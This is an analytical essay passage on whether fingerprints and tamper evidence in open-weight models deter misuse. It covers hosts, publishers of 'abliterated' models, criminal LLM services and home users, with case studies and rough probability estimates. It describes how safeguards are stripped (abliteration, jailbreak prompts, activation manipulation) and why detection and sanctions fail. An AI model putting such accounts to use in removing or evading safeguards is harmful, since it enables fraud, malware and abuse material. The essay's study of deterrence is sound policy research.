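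In the ideal version, a user who wants to ask the model a question first sends the owner a short code derived from the question. If the owner approves, it returns a permission token computed with a secret key. Without a valid token, the model gives poor answers. But the user has the whole model and can change it, so they could find and delete a separate program that checks the token before the model runs. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as training the model again.

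Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and can ask the model unlimited questions, because the answers alone contain enough information to rebuild it. They also show that a secure version could exist if indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides a program's workings from the person running it, could be applied to models of this kind. This result is theoretical, and they expect the full scheme to take years of research.

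The system built so far, OML 1.0, is more modest. It combines fingerprints with a financial penalty and is aimed at hosts, the companies that run a model for paying customers. Before handing over a copy, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions, with a different set for each host. The owner can later pose as a customer and ask the host's service those questions. The right answers show that the service runs the owner's model and, because the sets differ, whose copy it is. If the host did not get permission for those requests, it can lose money that it deposited in advance.

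This could work against a host that conceals only part of its business. Suppose the host reports 99 per cent of its requests to the owner and hides the rest at random. The owner sends 100 secret questions that the host cannot tell from ordinary ones. The chance that all 100 fall among the reported requests is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the owner has a 63 per cent chance of catching the host. With 500 questions, the chance rises above 99 per cent. The owner can do this as a customer, without observing much of the host's traffic.

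The deposit also addresses the weakness in the Cursor case, where detection was quick but the penalty was small. An owner who already holds the money can keep it without going to court or relying on public outcry. The owner can also easily identify the culprit from a list of who received which copy.

But OML 1.0 offers what Cheng and colleagues call "next-day security", or enforcement that follows the unauthorised use. They distinguish between getting paid and preventing harm. Payment can be enforced with penalties after the event, but loyalty, in their sense, requires a check before the model produces a harmful answer. The fingerprints would not deter a host that pays for every request and strips out the model's refusals, unless the owner's terms forbade this and somebody tested for it.

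Cheng and colleagues also list robustness under fine-tuning as an open problem. It is a large one for companies like Cursor, because three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into training after Cursor had Kimi's weights. It is unknown whether a fingerprint planted in Kimi would have survived that training. Hosts may also learn to recognise the secret questions, as Hoque and colleagues warned, and two hosts who compare their copies may be able to locate the differences.

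The biggest obstacle is how developers release open-weight models. Moonshot put Kimi K2.5 on Hugging Face, where everyone downloads the same file. To give each recipient a uniquely marked copy, Moonshot would have to know who the recipients were, and to collect deposits it would have to turn away anyone who refused to pay. That would be closer to a licensing scheme than an open-weight release. A recipient could also leak their copy, and the mark would then identify the leaker, who might not be the person misusing the model.

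### Correction without prevention

Cursor's case can support an optimistic view of tamper evidence. A developer found the base model within hours, and Cursor admitted it within about two days and credited Moonshot in its next account of the model. The Llama3-V team withdrew its model almost as quickly. Companies that sell access to a model cannot keep customers from examining its answers, and some customers will always have a reason to, whether curiosity or competition.

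On the pessimistic view, all this happened only after Cursor had left Kimi out. By March 2026 the Llama3-V and Pangu disputes were public knowledge in the industry, and Cursor had every reason to know that outsiders examine new models closely. If a well-known company with more than a million daily users leaves out the base model when exposure is nearly certain, a slightly better test is unlikely to deter it.

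These cases alone can't support either view, because of how they came to light. A company that names its base model because it fears exposure causes no scandal, and neither does one that hides its base model and gets away with it, so successful deterrence and successful concealment both go unnoticed. To estimate the effect of tamper evidence, researchers would need to know what share of companies disclose their base models, and whether that share rises after a reliable test becomes widely known. Airbnb's openness about Qwen isn't evidence of deterrence, since nothing suggests that fear of a lineage test prompted it.

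Moonshot's clause protects its name, and the Llama3-V and Pangu accusations were about credit for other people's work, so none of the three disputes was about removed safeguards. Nobody accused Cursor of making Kimi K2.5 more willing to help with crime. Cursor's 50,000 business customers wanted working code, and a model that explains how to make poison would have earned the company nothing and put those contracts at risk. Companies like Cursor had the least reason to misuse a model, so even strong evidence that fingerprints deter them would not show much about whether fingerprints deter people who want a model with its safeguards removed.

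If a company removes safeguards from a product on public sale, customers can find out more directly by asking the product a dangerous question than by checking its origin marks. Knowing the base model becomes useful afterwards, in working out who was at fault. If the base model refuses a request and the product complies, the company's own changes are the likely cause, whether or not it meant to weaken the refusals. That could matter to a regulator or an injured customer, and a careful company might therefore test its product before release. Companies that advertise a lack of refusals are in a different position, since they aren't hiding the alteration.

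A company may also run a stripped model only for its own staff. A developer like Fynn then has no public interface to inspect, and an outside owner cannot send the model secret questions. Employees may still report what they see, as the anonymous writer in the Pangu affair claimed to be doing. The company may also have auditors, and business customers who can write a right of inspection into a contract.

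## Does it deter people who publish or sell stripped models?

People who publish stripped models usually advertise the alteration. They put it in the model's name or make it the selling point, so outsiders can learn of it without running a test.

### Models labelled by their makers

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The count probably relies on names and labels that uploaders chose, so it would miss models whose uploaders didn't disclose the change. It may also include some models more than once, because people often upload the same model in several compressed sizes.

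Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, has contributed to the growth. Its author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times article that carried the report, does not independently verify either figure. There were probably far fewer than 13 million users, since one person can download many models and automated systems also download copies.

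The labels seem to be accurate. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test by Alice, a company that sells AI security services. Alice used Heretic to alter six models, then gave the original and altered versions 110 dangerous requests on subjects such as chemical weapons and phishing. The originals consistently refused, while the altered versions complied with 96 to 100 per cent of the requests. Alice profits from concern about such models, and Orr's post does not report how many of the answers were correct.

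Weidmann speaks to reporters under his own name and says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so being identified would not embarrass him. Some publishers may also enjoy the credit, and better evidence of who altered a model would increase their recognition as well as their risk.

### Selling access openly

Abliteration.ai, a company founded in Palo Alto, California, in 2025, runs stripped models on its own servers and charges for access. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company's latest product is a version of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, with many of the usual safeguards removed. Abliteration.ai launched it a month after Z.AI released the original.

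A banner on the company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, reads "GLM-5.3 is live as Abliterated Large v2", so a lineage test could only confirm what the company already advertises. The company offers the service to security testers, companies that moderate online content, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. Customers can write their own rules for which requests the company's software allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

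Evidence about the model would be less useful than evidence about Abliteration.ai's customers, which the company may not have. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its home page also advertises "zero retention by default", which presumably means it doesn't keep customers' requests and answers. If a customer used the service to commit a crime, investigators might be able to trace the output to GLM-5.3 and then to Abliteration.ai, but not to the customer.

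Cursor risked embarrassment because it hadn't named its base model, but Abliteration.ai doesn't run that risk because everyone already knows what it sells. It also faces little legal risk. Gizmodo found no federal policy that requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, called it "alarming" that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation.

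Z.AI also seems to have little claim against Abliteration.ai. Before publishing the weights, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. If GLM-5.3 has the same terms, Abliteration.ai is free to modify it and sell the result.

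### Subscriptions on criminal forums

Criminal sellers also advertise their lack of safeguards, though they hide their identities and sometimes the model they use. In August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement on the hacking forum Exploit for a service called Luciferus. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the seller, who used the name "Optimus_Prime", promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" for $35 to $75 a month. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely and received code, which it did not run.

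The seller claimed that Luciferus ran on its own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Alibaba's Qwen. A good fingerprint test might settle which model it uses, and the result would probably embarrass the seller, because buyers would learn that they were paying for something similar to a free download. But it is clear without the test that the service writes malware, and the test would not reveal who "Optimus_Prime" is.

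*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this trade. Its title is a word they coined for malicious services built on language models. They examined 212 of these services from 2023, 14 of which were commercial. To find the commercial ones, they searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords, collected 13,353 listings, narrowed them to 25 with GPT-4's help, and checked those by hand. They obtained working samples of nine services, two for free and seven by purchase. One seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them, and three others took payment but never supplied access.

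The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people can build chatbots on top of existing models. The researchers searched for projects with suspicious descriptions, then sent each one requests for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. They counted a project as malicious if it produced at least one usable result.

Very few of these services relied on stripped open-weight models. Of the 198 public projects, 196 used closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, mostly with prompts written to get around the safeguards. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an "uncensored" descendant of Meta's Llama. Of the seven commercial services whose model Lin and colleagues identified, six used OpenAI models and one, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2. Marks in open-weight models would therefore have been irrelevant to all but three of these 205 services and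 projects.

Open-weight models may now matter more to this trade. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the security company Cato Networks traced tools sold on hacking forums to xAI's Grok and Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. ReliaQuest, another security company, finds that forum users now mostly discuss leading commercial models and uncensored open-weight ones, and mention purpose-built criminal models less often.

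Lin and colleagues also tested a form of attribution on three services whose models they could not identify directly. They collected 15,114 responses from six candidate models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. The classifier was right about 87 per cent of the time, and its results for the three services agreed with the sellers' statements or with evidence from the services' network traffic.

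By March 2024, only four of the nine sampled services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI withdrew the old models they used, and two because their websites had closed. WormGPT, the best known, had taken $28,325 in cryptocurrency in under two months, though some buyers complained that they had received nothing. Its seller announced its closure and blamed media pressure. Publicity may have deterred that seller, but The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes later versions with the same name that other criminals adapted from existing models.

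OpenAI shut down a service by withdrawing the model behind it, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. FreedomGPT, the one service that Lin and colleagues linked to an open-weight model, was still running.

### What Hugging Face forbids and removes

Most publishers of stripped models depend on a legitimate company to host their files, and that company can remove them. Hugging Face's terms of service let it take down any content at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a third-party record. Its content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans content that is unlawful, fraudulent or intentionally deceptive, and sexual content made without explicit consent. The policy also requires users to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist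 material. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts for violations.

A strict reading of the duty to reduce risk might cover many stripped models. In the tests for the Financial Times, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of models labelled "abliterated", so it evidently does not consider removing refusals a violation in itself.

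Hugging Face has removed other kinds of model, though not consistently. It took down several models that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing but kept hosting similar models of Joe Biden, who was then US president, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which Transformer said violated the site's policy. The research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site generated fake nude images without any attempt to get around their safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

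Good evidence makes little difference if the host does not act on it, as a related case shows. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that recreate real people, under pressure from payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Users also built a separate website where anyone could enter a deleted model's old name, address or hash and find the new copy.

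404 Media found the copies using data from two University of Zurich researchers, who had kept a list of the deleted models and their hashes. Hugging Face could have compared the same hashes with the files on its servers. They would probably still have matched, because the uploaders wanted exact copies. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models.

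### Which step fails?

For a labelled model on Hugging Face, the first three steps towards a penalty are almost free. Anyone can see the model, the label replaces the test, and the label is probably right. With those three probabilities close to 1, the formula reduces to

p ≈ P(identified) × P(sanctioned)

The table compares this case with the two kinds of seller.

| Step | Publisher on Hugging Face | Abliteration.ai | Criminal seller |
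|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Public listing | Public website | Forum advertisement |
| Tested | The label makes a test unnecessary | The banner names the base model | A buyer can test the service |
| Test is right | Probably | Probably | Source model often uncertain |
| Identified | Account name, sometimes a real name | Registered company | Rarely |
| Sanctioned | Rarely | No sign of any | Rarely |

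For open publishers and Abliteration.ai, the failure is plainly in the last step. Even a perfect fingerprint would leave p close to zero.

Criminal sellers are harder to identify as well as to punish. Lin and colleagues found that the registration records for two services' websites hid the owners' names, and that sellers took payment in cryptocurrency. The researchers had agreed not to identify sellers, so their study does not show how hard it would be for the police to do so. But knowing that a service runs on Qwen or Llama would not help the police much, since anyone can download either model.

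Outside pressure has changed behaviour in some cases, which supports the view that sanctions are what is missing. Civitai changed its rules when payment processors threatened its business, although it had long been widely known what the site hosted. Reporting evidence to a host without threatening a penalty seems to have had a limited effect. Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT about the 198 malicious projects in late 2023, and 150 were still available in March 2024. FlowGPT never replied. Poe asked for a list of names, but Lin and colleagues could not tell whether their report led to the later removals.

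Still, better evidence would become useful if hosts did start to penalise publishers. People who now put "abliterated" in a model's name would have a reason to call it "Test model" instead, as Civitai's users did. Hugging Face would then need to find unlabelled models, which would be much easier for it than for most examiners because it has the weights. It could run a lineage test to identify the base model, then send harmful requests to both models and compare the answers. The results of Alice's test suggest that the difference would usually be easy to see. An uploader could encrypt the file, but ordinary users would then need to get a key and instructions elsewhere.

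Such a check would also flag models that had lost their refusals by accident or for good reasons. The host would have to decide what to do about these, as it would about models openly labelled as stripped. Hugging Face's terms of service already let it make that decision, and legal duties might force it to.

### Reasons to leave publishers alone

Hosts may hesitate partly because security work often involves requests that a cautious model refuses. In July 2026 Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse logs from an attack on its own systems, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model with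 its safeguards intact, so the episode supports open weights more than it supports stripped models.

Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that models without safeguards also help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack. SC Media reports that some security companies find these models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

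Weidmann offered NPR a broader defence, saying that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and warns that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

The comparison with search engines leaves out that a search company can remove a result and record who looked for it, while nobody can do either for a model on a private computer. Hunter also worries that some abliterated models encourage users who describe violent plans, which a list of search results would not do. But Weidmann's point about power does not depend on the comparison, and someone who accepts that point will regard publishing a stripped model as a public service. The prospect of exposure alone would not stop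 such a person, though a penalty might.

### Would deterring publishers reduce private misuse?

If most private users get their stripped models from publishers, a host or government could reduce private misuse by deterring those publishers, who are fairly few and act in public. It wouldn't need to see what happens on anyone's computer.

The size of the effect would depend on two shares. Let r be the share of private users who download a ready-made stripped model rather than making one. Let q be the share of those downloaders who would get one anyway if publishers stopped, from a saved copy, another host or a do-it-yourself tool. If nothing else changes, private use falls by

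r × (1 − q)

If r is 0.9, private use falls by 72 per cent when q is 0.2, but by only 9 per cent when q is 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has good data on either share.

Weidmann's figures suggest r is high. Thirteen million downloads of 3,500 models is about 3,700 per model, so people who download stripped models seem to outnumber those who make them. But the figures leave out anyone who strips a model at home and never uploads it, so they overstate r.

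The evidence on q is less encouraging. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Schwartz told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. By April 2026, according to Orr, 17,800 people had starred Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Even with an easy tool available, some people who will download a file won't install an unfamiliar program, and the least committed users would probably give up first. A fraudster who expects to make money would be more persistent.

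Civitai's ban gives a rough idea of how many banned models reappear elsewhere. The 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. The total may be higher, because volunteers were still uploading more and there may have been copies on other sites. Volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case well over a tenth of users could still find what they wanted.

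Deterring publishers can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, but it would have more effect on future models. Stripped versions of today's models will gradually fall behind newer ones, and a would-be offender who wanted a more capable model would have to get a stripped copy from someone else or strip it themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from all open-weight models, so new releases are unlikely to be much harder to strip.

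The supply argument therefore depends on deterring toolmakers as well as publishers, but marks in models do not affect toolmakers. Heretic is a program, so it contains no model whose origin a fingerprint could reveal. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because of its educational value. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

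## Does it deter individuals who run a stripped model at home?

A person who strips a model with a tool like Heretic and uses it alone has no customers who might query it and no hosting company that might delete it. Once the model is on the computer, it can run offline, as WXXI News explains. Any risk to this user therefore comes from traces that reach other people.

### Six kinds of trace

Few of the traces that a home user can leave show that anyone altered a model.

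| Trace | Who holds it | Tampering? | Use? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download or account record | Model host, internet provider | Only if the file was already a stripped model | No | No |
| Rented computer or storage | Cloud company | Only if the company opens the files | Hours of processing, stored files | Only if the files are themselves illegal |
| Shared outputs | Recipients, online platforms | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes |
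| The user's own talk | Whoever hears or reads it | A claim | A claim | At most an intention |
| Informants | Family, colleagues, bystanders | Rarely | What they saw | Sometimes |
| Device examined for another reason | Police, probation officers | Yes, if the model is still there | Yes, if prompts or outputs remain | Often |

Download records are weak evidence of misuse. A host such as Hugging Face can log which account or network address fetched a file. If the file's name includes "abliterated", the log shows that someone obtained an altered model, but not that they ran it. Someone who downloads the original and strips it at home leaves the same record as an ordinary user. The records also pick out far too many people. If, hypothetically, a million people downloaded stripped models and 100 of them planned serious harm, an investigator with the complete list would have to clear 9,999 people,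 many of them security testers or merely curious, for each one worth pursuing.

Someone whose laptop can't run a large model may rent a computer from a cloud company. This is not strictly private use, since the company owns the machine. It also knows who pays and for how many hours. Some storage companies look for illegal images among their customers' files. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) describes the case of Adam Blocker, whom Dropbox reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Blocker argued that Dropbox's cooperation with NCMEC turned its check into a government search, but the appeal court was sceptical. The case was not presented as involving AI. Dropbox reported him because of the files he stored, and did not need to know how they were made.

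Some users talk online about what they do with these models. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by WXXI News, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim is the only evidence, and the person may have run a stripped model at home, paid for a service like Abliteration.ai, or made the story up. A fingerprint test could help to settle which, but only after someone had found the person and the computer, when the police would have more urgent things to investigate. The other examples from WXXI News are also online posts. Several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was advised to try Heretic.

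### How four offenders came to notice

The best records of offline misuse come from prosecutions over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making these images. The cases are an imperfect guide to text models, because the images themselves can be illegal, while a text model's dangerous answers usually are not.

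In the leading case, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Circuit Judge Lee (2026) recounts that in October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC for apparently sending AI-generated images to a minor. In the same conversation, the user had said he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and laptop under a warrant. Prosecutors allege that he had installed the model on the laptop and added components that extended what it could depict. According to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, investigators also recovered the text prompts he had used. It is hard to see why anyone would have searched the laptop if he had not sent those messages.

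Joel Kerbrat, a Missouri man with an earlier conviction, was caught because a court had placed him under supervision for life. According to the Justice Department's *Missouri Sex Offender Admits Producing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, his probation officer visited him in July 2024, saw a laptop in plain view and found an image-generating program on it. Kerbrat admitted making illegal images with the program, and had also used a website to make them hundreds of times. He pleaded guilty to failing to register his online accounts, a duty that followed from his earlier conviction, rather than to making the images.

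In Alaska, Anthaney O'Connor came to the attention of the police in August 2024 when he reported another man's sexual interest in children, according to the Justice Department's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography*. Officers then searched O'Connor's own phone, according to the department's *Anchorage man arrested for receiving, distributing, possessing child pornography*. He was sentenced to 5.8 years for receiving illegal images and creating others with AI.

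The fourth man, Jeremy Koppenhaver, was using an AI website rather than an offline model. Another customer in a coffee shop in Springfield, Missouri, reported him, and police took his laptop (the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026)). A bystander could have noticed an offline program just as easily, but not if he had been alone at home.

In all four cases, a person or a company saw a message, a screen or a device, and nobody had tested a model. Court records leave out home users whom nobody notices, so they can't show how many there are.

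### What the Internet Watch Foundation can see

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. Its analysts warned in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) that offenders can legally download everything they need and then produce images "offline, with no opportunity for detection". The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes detection as "exceptionally difficult" for LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a model produces, because they are easy to share privately and run without any connection to the site they came from.

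"No opportunity" is accurate for the moment of generation but too strong for what happens afterward, as Kerbrat's probation officer showed. Many people who generate images also share them. In one month of 2023, the IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 criminal under British law.

The IWF recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It looks only at publicly accessible parts of the internet, which excludes encrypted chats and most material behind a payment barrier, so these counts don't measure private generation. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that such totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. Better video models became available in 2025, so the growth is probably real, but we can't tell from it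 how many people generate videos without sharing them.

An image file sometimes contains the names of the model, software and LoRAs that produced it, which identifies the model without any deliberate mark. But the IWF notes that users can often remove this information entirely.

### The advantage of keeping quiet

Users control some of these channels and not others. Suppose that in a given year a home user has a 5 per cent chance of coming to notice through shared outputs, 2 per cent through talk, 0.5 per cent through an informant and 0.3 per cent because someone examines the device for an unrelated reason. If the channels are independent, the observation probability for the year is

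1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.997) ≈ 0.076

For a user who shares nothing and tells nobody, only the last two channels remain:

1 − (0.995 × 0.997) ≈ 0.008

These numbers are invented, and the channels are not really independent, since a talkative user also gives informants more to report. But in this example, staying silent cuts the risk of being noticed almost tenfold, and someone who wants the model only for private purposes gives up nothing by doing so. A fingerprint in the weights changes none of the four probabilities.

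A fraudster who runs a stripped model at home still has to send its phishing messages to victims. Those messages are evidence of fraud, but whether anyone can tell which model wrote them depends on marks in the text, not in the model's weights.

Publicity about fingerprints might still make some users more careful about sharing. This would help with abuse images of real children, because circulation adds to the harm, but it would not reduce private generation. Privacy may be part of the attraction. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff list the anonymity of locally run models among the circumstances that can contribute to offending.

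### Misuse that leaves the weights alone

Even an examiner with full access to the computer may find nothing altered, because a model's safeguards can be weakened without changing its stored weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested three open-weight models, two of which had special training or defences meant to make their safeguards last. Manipulating the models' instructions, or their internal activity while they were running, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers.

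Some ways of stripping a model leave the file on disk identical to the one the developer released. A hash check or lineage test would correctly match it to the original but wouldn't reveal that the safeguards had been removed. A defence lawyer could even present the match as a sign of innocence. LoRAs cause a milder form of the same problem because they leave the base model's weights frozen and store the changes separately. The base file would pass a check, so the examiner would have to find and test the add-on.

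Some misuse doesn't require getting around safeguards. An ordinary model will write a polite email asking a customer to confirm an address, and only the sender knows that the email is for phishing.

### Possession at home and the First Amendment

US law limits what prosecutors can do even when they have a complete record of what someone generated. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025. On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal.

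The court's reasoning, in the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), starts from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish mere possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for images of real children, because a ban protects the victims and shrinks the market. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) held that this justification does not extend to computer-generated images that involve no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers generated images if they are obscene. Anderegg had the images at home, they were allegedly obscene, and the government conceded that they depicted no real child.

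Prosecutors argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the offence involved interstate commerce, as Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Downloading a model from a public website therefore did not remove the constitutional protection for possessing its outputs at home. The government also argued that generated images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real images and make it harder to prosecute people who hold them. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and the appeal court considered itself bound by that decision despite "some misgivings".

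The protection does not include a right to distribute obscene material, transport it between states or have someone else supply it. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, including production, and anyone who generates an image at home has produced it. The appeal court did not have to decide whether *Stanley* also protects production. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* points out that most other federal cases over AI-generated abuse images involve altered pictures of real children. The reasoning of *Osborne* is likely to matter more in those cases.

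Other courts may also disagree. In Ohio, which is outside the Seventh Circuit, a federal judge rejected Cody Prater's First Amendment challenge, and a jury then convicted him of offences including possession of obscene AI-generated images (the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*). Two of the three judges in Anderegg's appeal asked the Supreme Court for guidance in an appropriate case. The government ordinarily has 90 days to ask the Court for review, and there was no public sign by early October that it had.

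*Stanley* concerned obscenity, but its principle is that the state has no business telling people what to read or watch at home. An American prosecutor who wanted to punish someone only for reading a stripped model's answers would have to overcome that principle. Police also generally need a warrant to search a home, and a warrant requires good reason to suspect a crime. Proof that someone altered an open-weight model is not such a reason, because altering one is generally legal.

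According to the IWF, the UK Parliament was close in March 2026 to passing a bill that would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. Under such a law, possessing a model found on a seized laptop could itself be an offence. But the prosecution would have to show what the model was for, which a lineage test does not show.

### Evidence on a seized device

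Tamper evidence is more useful once the police have seized the computer, because examiners then have the weights and can run any test they like. The charges against Anderegg require proof that he acted "knowingly", and someone in his position might claim that the software produced illegal images by accident. Evidence of deliberate changes to the model would make that claim harder to believe. The alleged add-ons on his laptop already undermine it somewhat, although investigators found them by searching the disk. Matching a seized model to a published one could also lead the police to the redistributor.

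How much this deters anyone depends on how much it adds to evidence that the police would have anyway:

extra risk = P(device examined) × [P(penalty with tamper evidence) − P(penalty without it)]

If someone examines the device every time a user like the quiet one in the example above comes to notice, the first factor is 0.008. When the prompts and outputs are still on the disk, a conviction may be likely without any test of the model. If the test raises the chance of a penalty from 0.60 to 0.62, the extra risk is 0.00016, or 1 in 6,250. The test might matter more if the user has deleted the outputs but kept the model. If it then raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.30, the extra risk is 1 in 625. This second estimate is generous because possessing a stripped model is not usually a crime, and a user careful enough to delete the outputs would probably delete the model too.

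Fear of later discovery is a better argument, because the risk grows over time. If there is a 0.3 per cent chance each year that someone examines the device for an unrelated reason, a user who keeps everything for 20 years faces a total chance of 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6 per cent. O'Connor probably did not expect a report about someone else to lead to a search of his own phone. British law enforcement tries to encourage this fear. Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* includes a statement that puts arrests for online child sexual abuse at nearly 1,000 a month and says offenders "should be under no illusion that they will be caught". Some people who believe this will presumably decide not to generate images.

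But they fear a search of the device, which they would face whether or not the model carried a mark. A penalty that may come in ten years also probably deters less than a prompt one, and a user can remove most of the risk by deleting the files. Of the four men, Kerbrat had the most reason to expect an inspection, yet he left the laptop where his probation officer could see it. One case proves little, but this one is evidence against the idea that fear of discovery deters misuse.

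### What would test the claim

To find out whether tamper evidence deters home users, researchers would have to compare private misuse among people who know about the marks with private misuse among people who don't, but nobody has a reliable measure of private misuse. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to track how people use open-weight models, and WXXI News describes the evidence about altered models as anecdotal.

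An anonymous survey could supply a rough measure if it protected people who admit to misuse. In one established method, each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails, so that no individual "yes" reveals anything. If y is the share who say yes and π is the true share of misusers, then

y = ½ + π/2, so π = 2y − 1

A result of 53 per cent would imply that 6 per cent had misused a model, but protecting respondents makes that estimate less precise. With 10,000 respondents, its margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so repeated surveys of that size could not reliably detect a fall from 6 to 5 per cent after a developer announced a fingerprint. They would also miss the most serious offenders, who are few and have little reason to answer.

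Hugging Face could run a cleaner experiment by showing a random half of visitors to a model's page a notice that the model carries a fingerprint, then comparing how many in each half download it and what those who don't download it choose instead. This would measure how much the notice leads people to avoid the marked model and some of the switching to other models, but not what anyone did at home.

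Police could also record how many of the devices they examine for unrelated reasons contain a stripped model, whether that model carried a publicised mark, and what first led them to the device. Several years of these records might show whether marked models turn up less often than their popularity would predict. No study of any of these three kinds seems to have been published.

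## Does it deter states?

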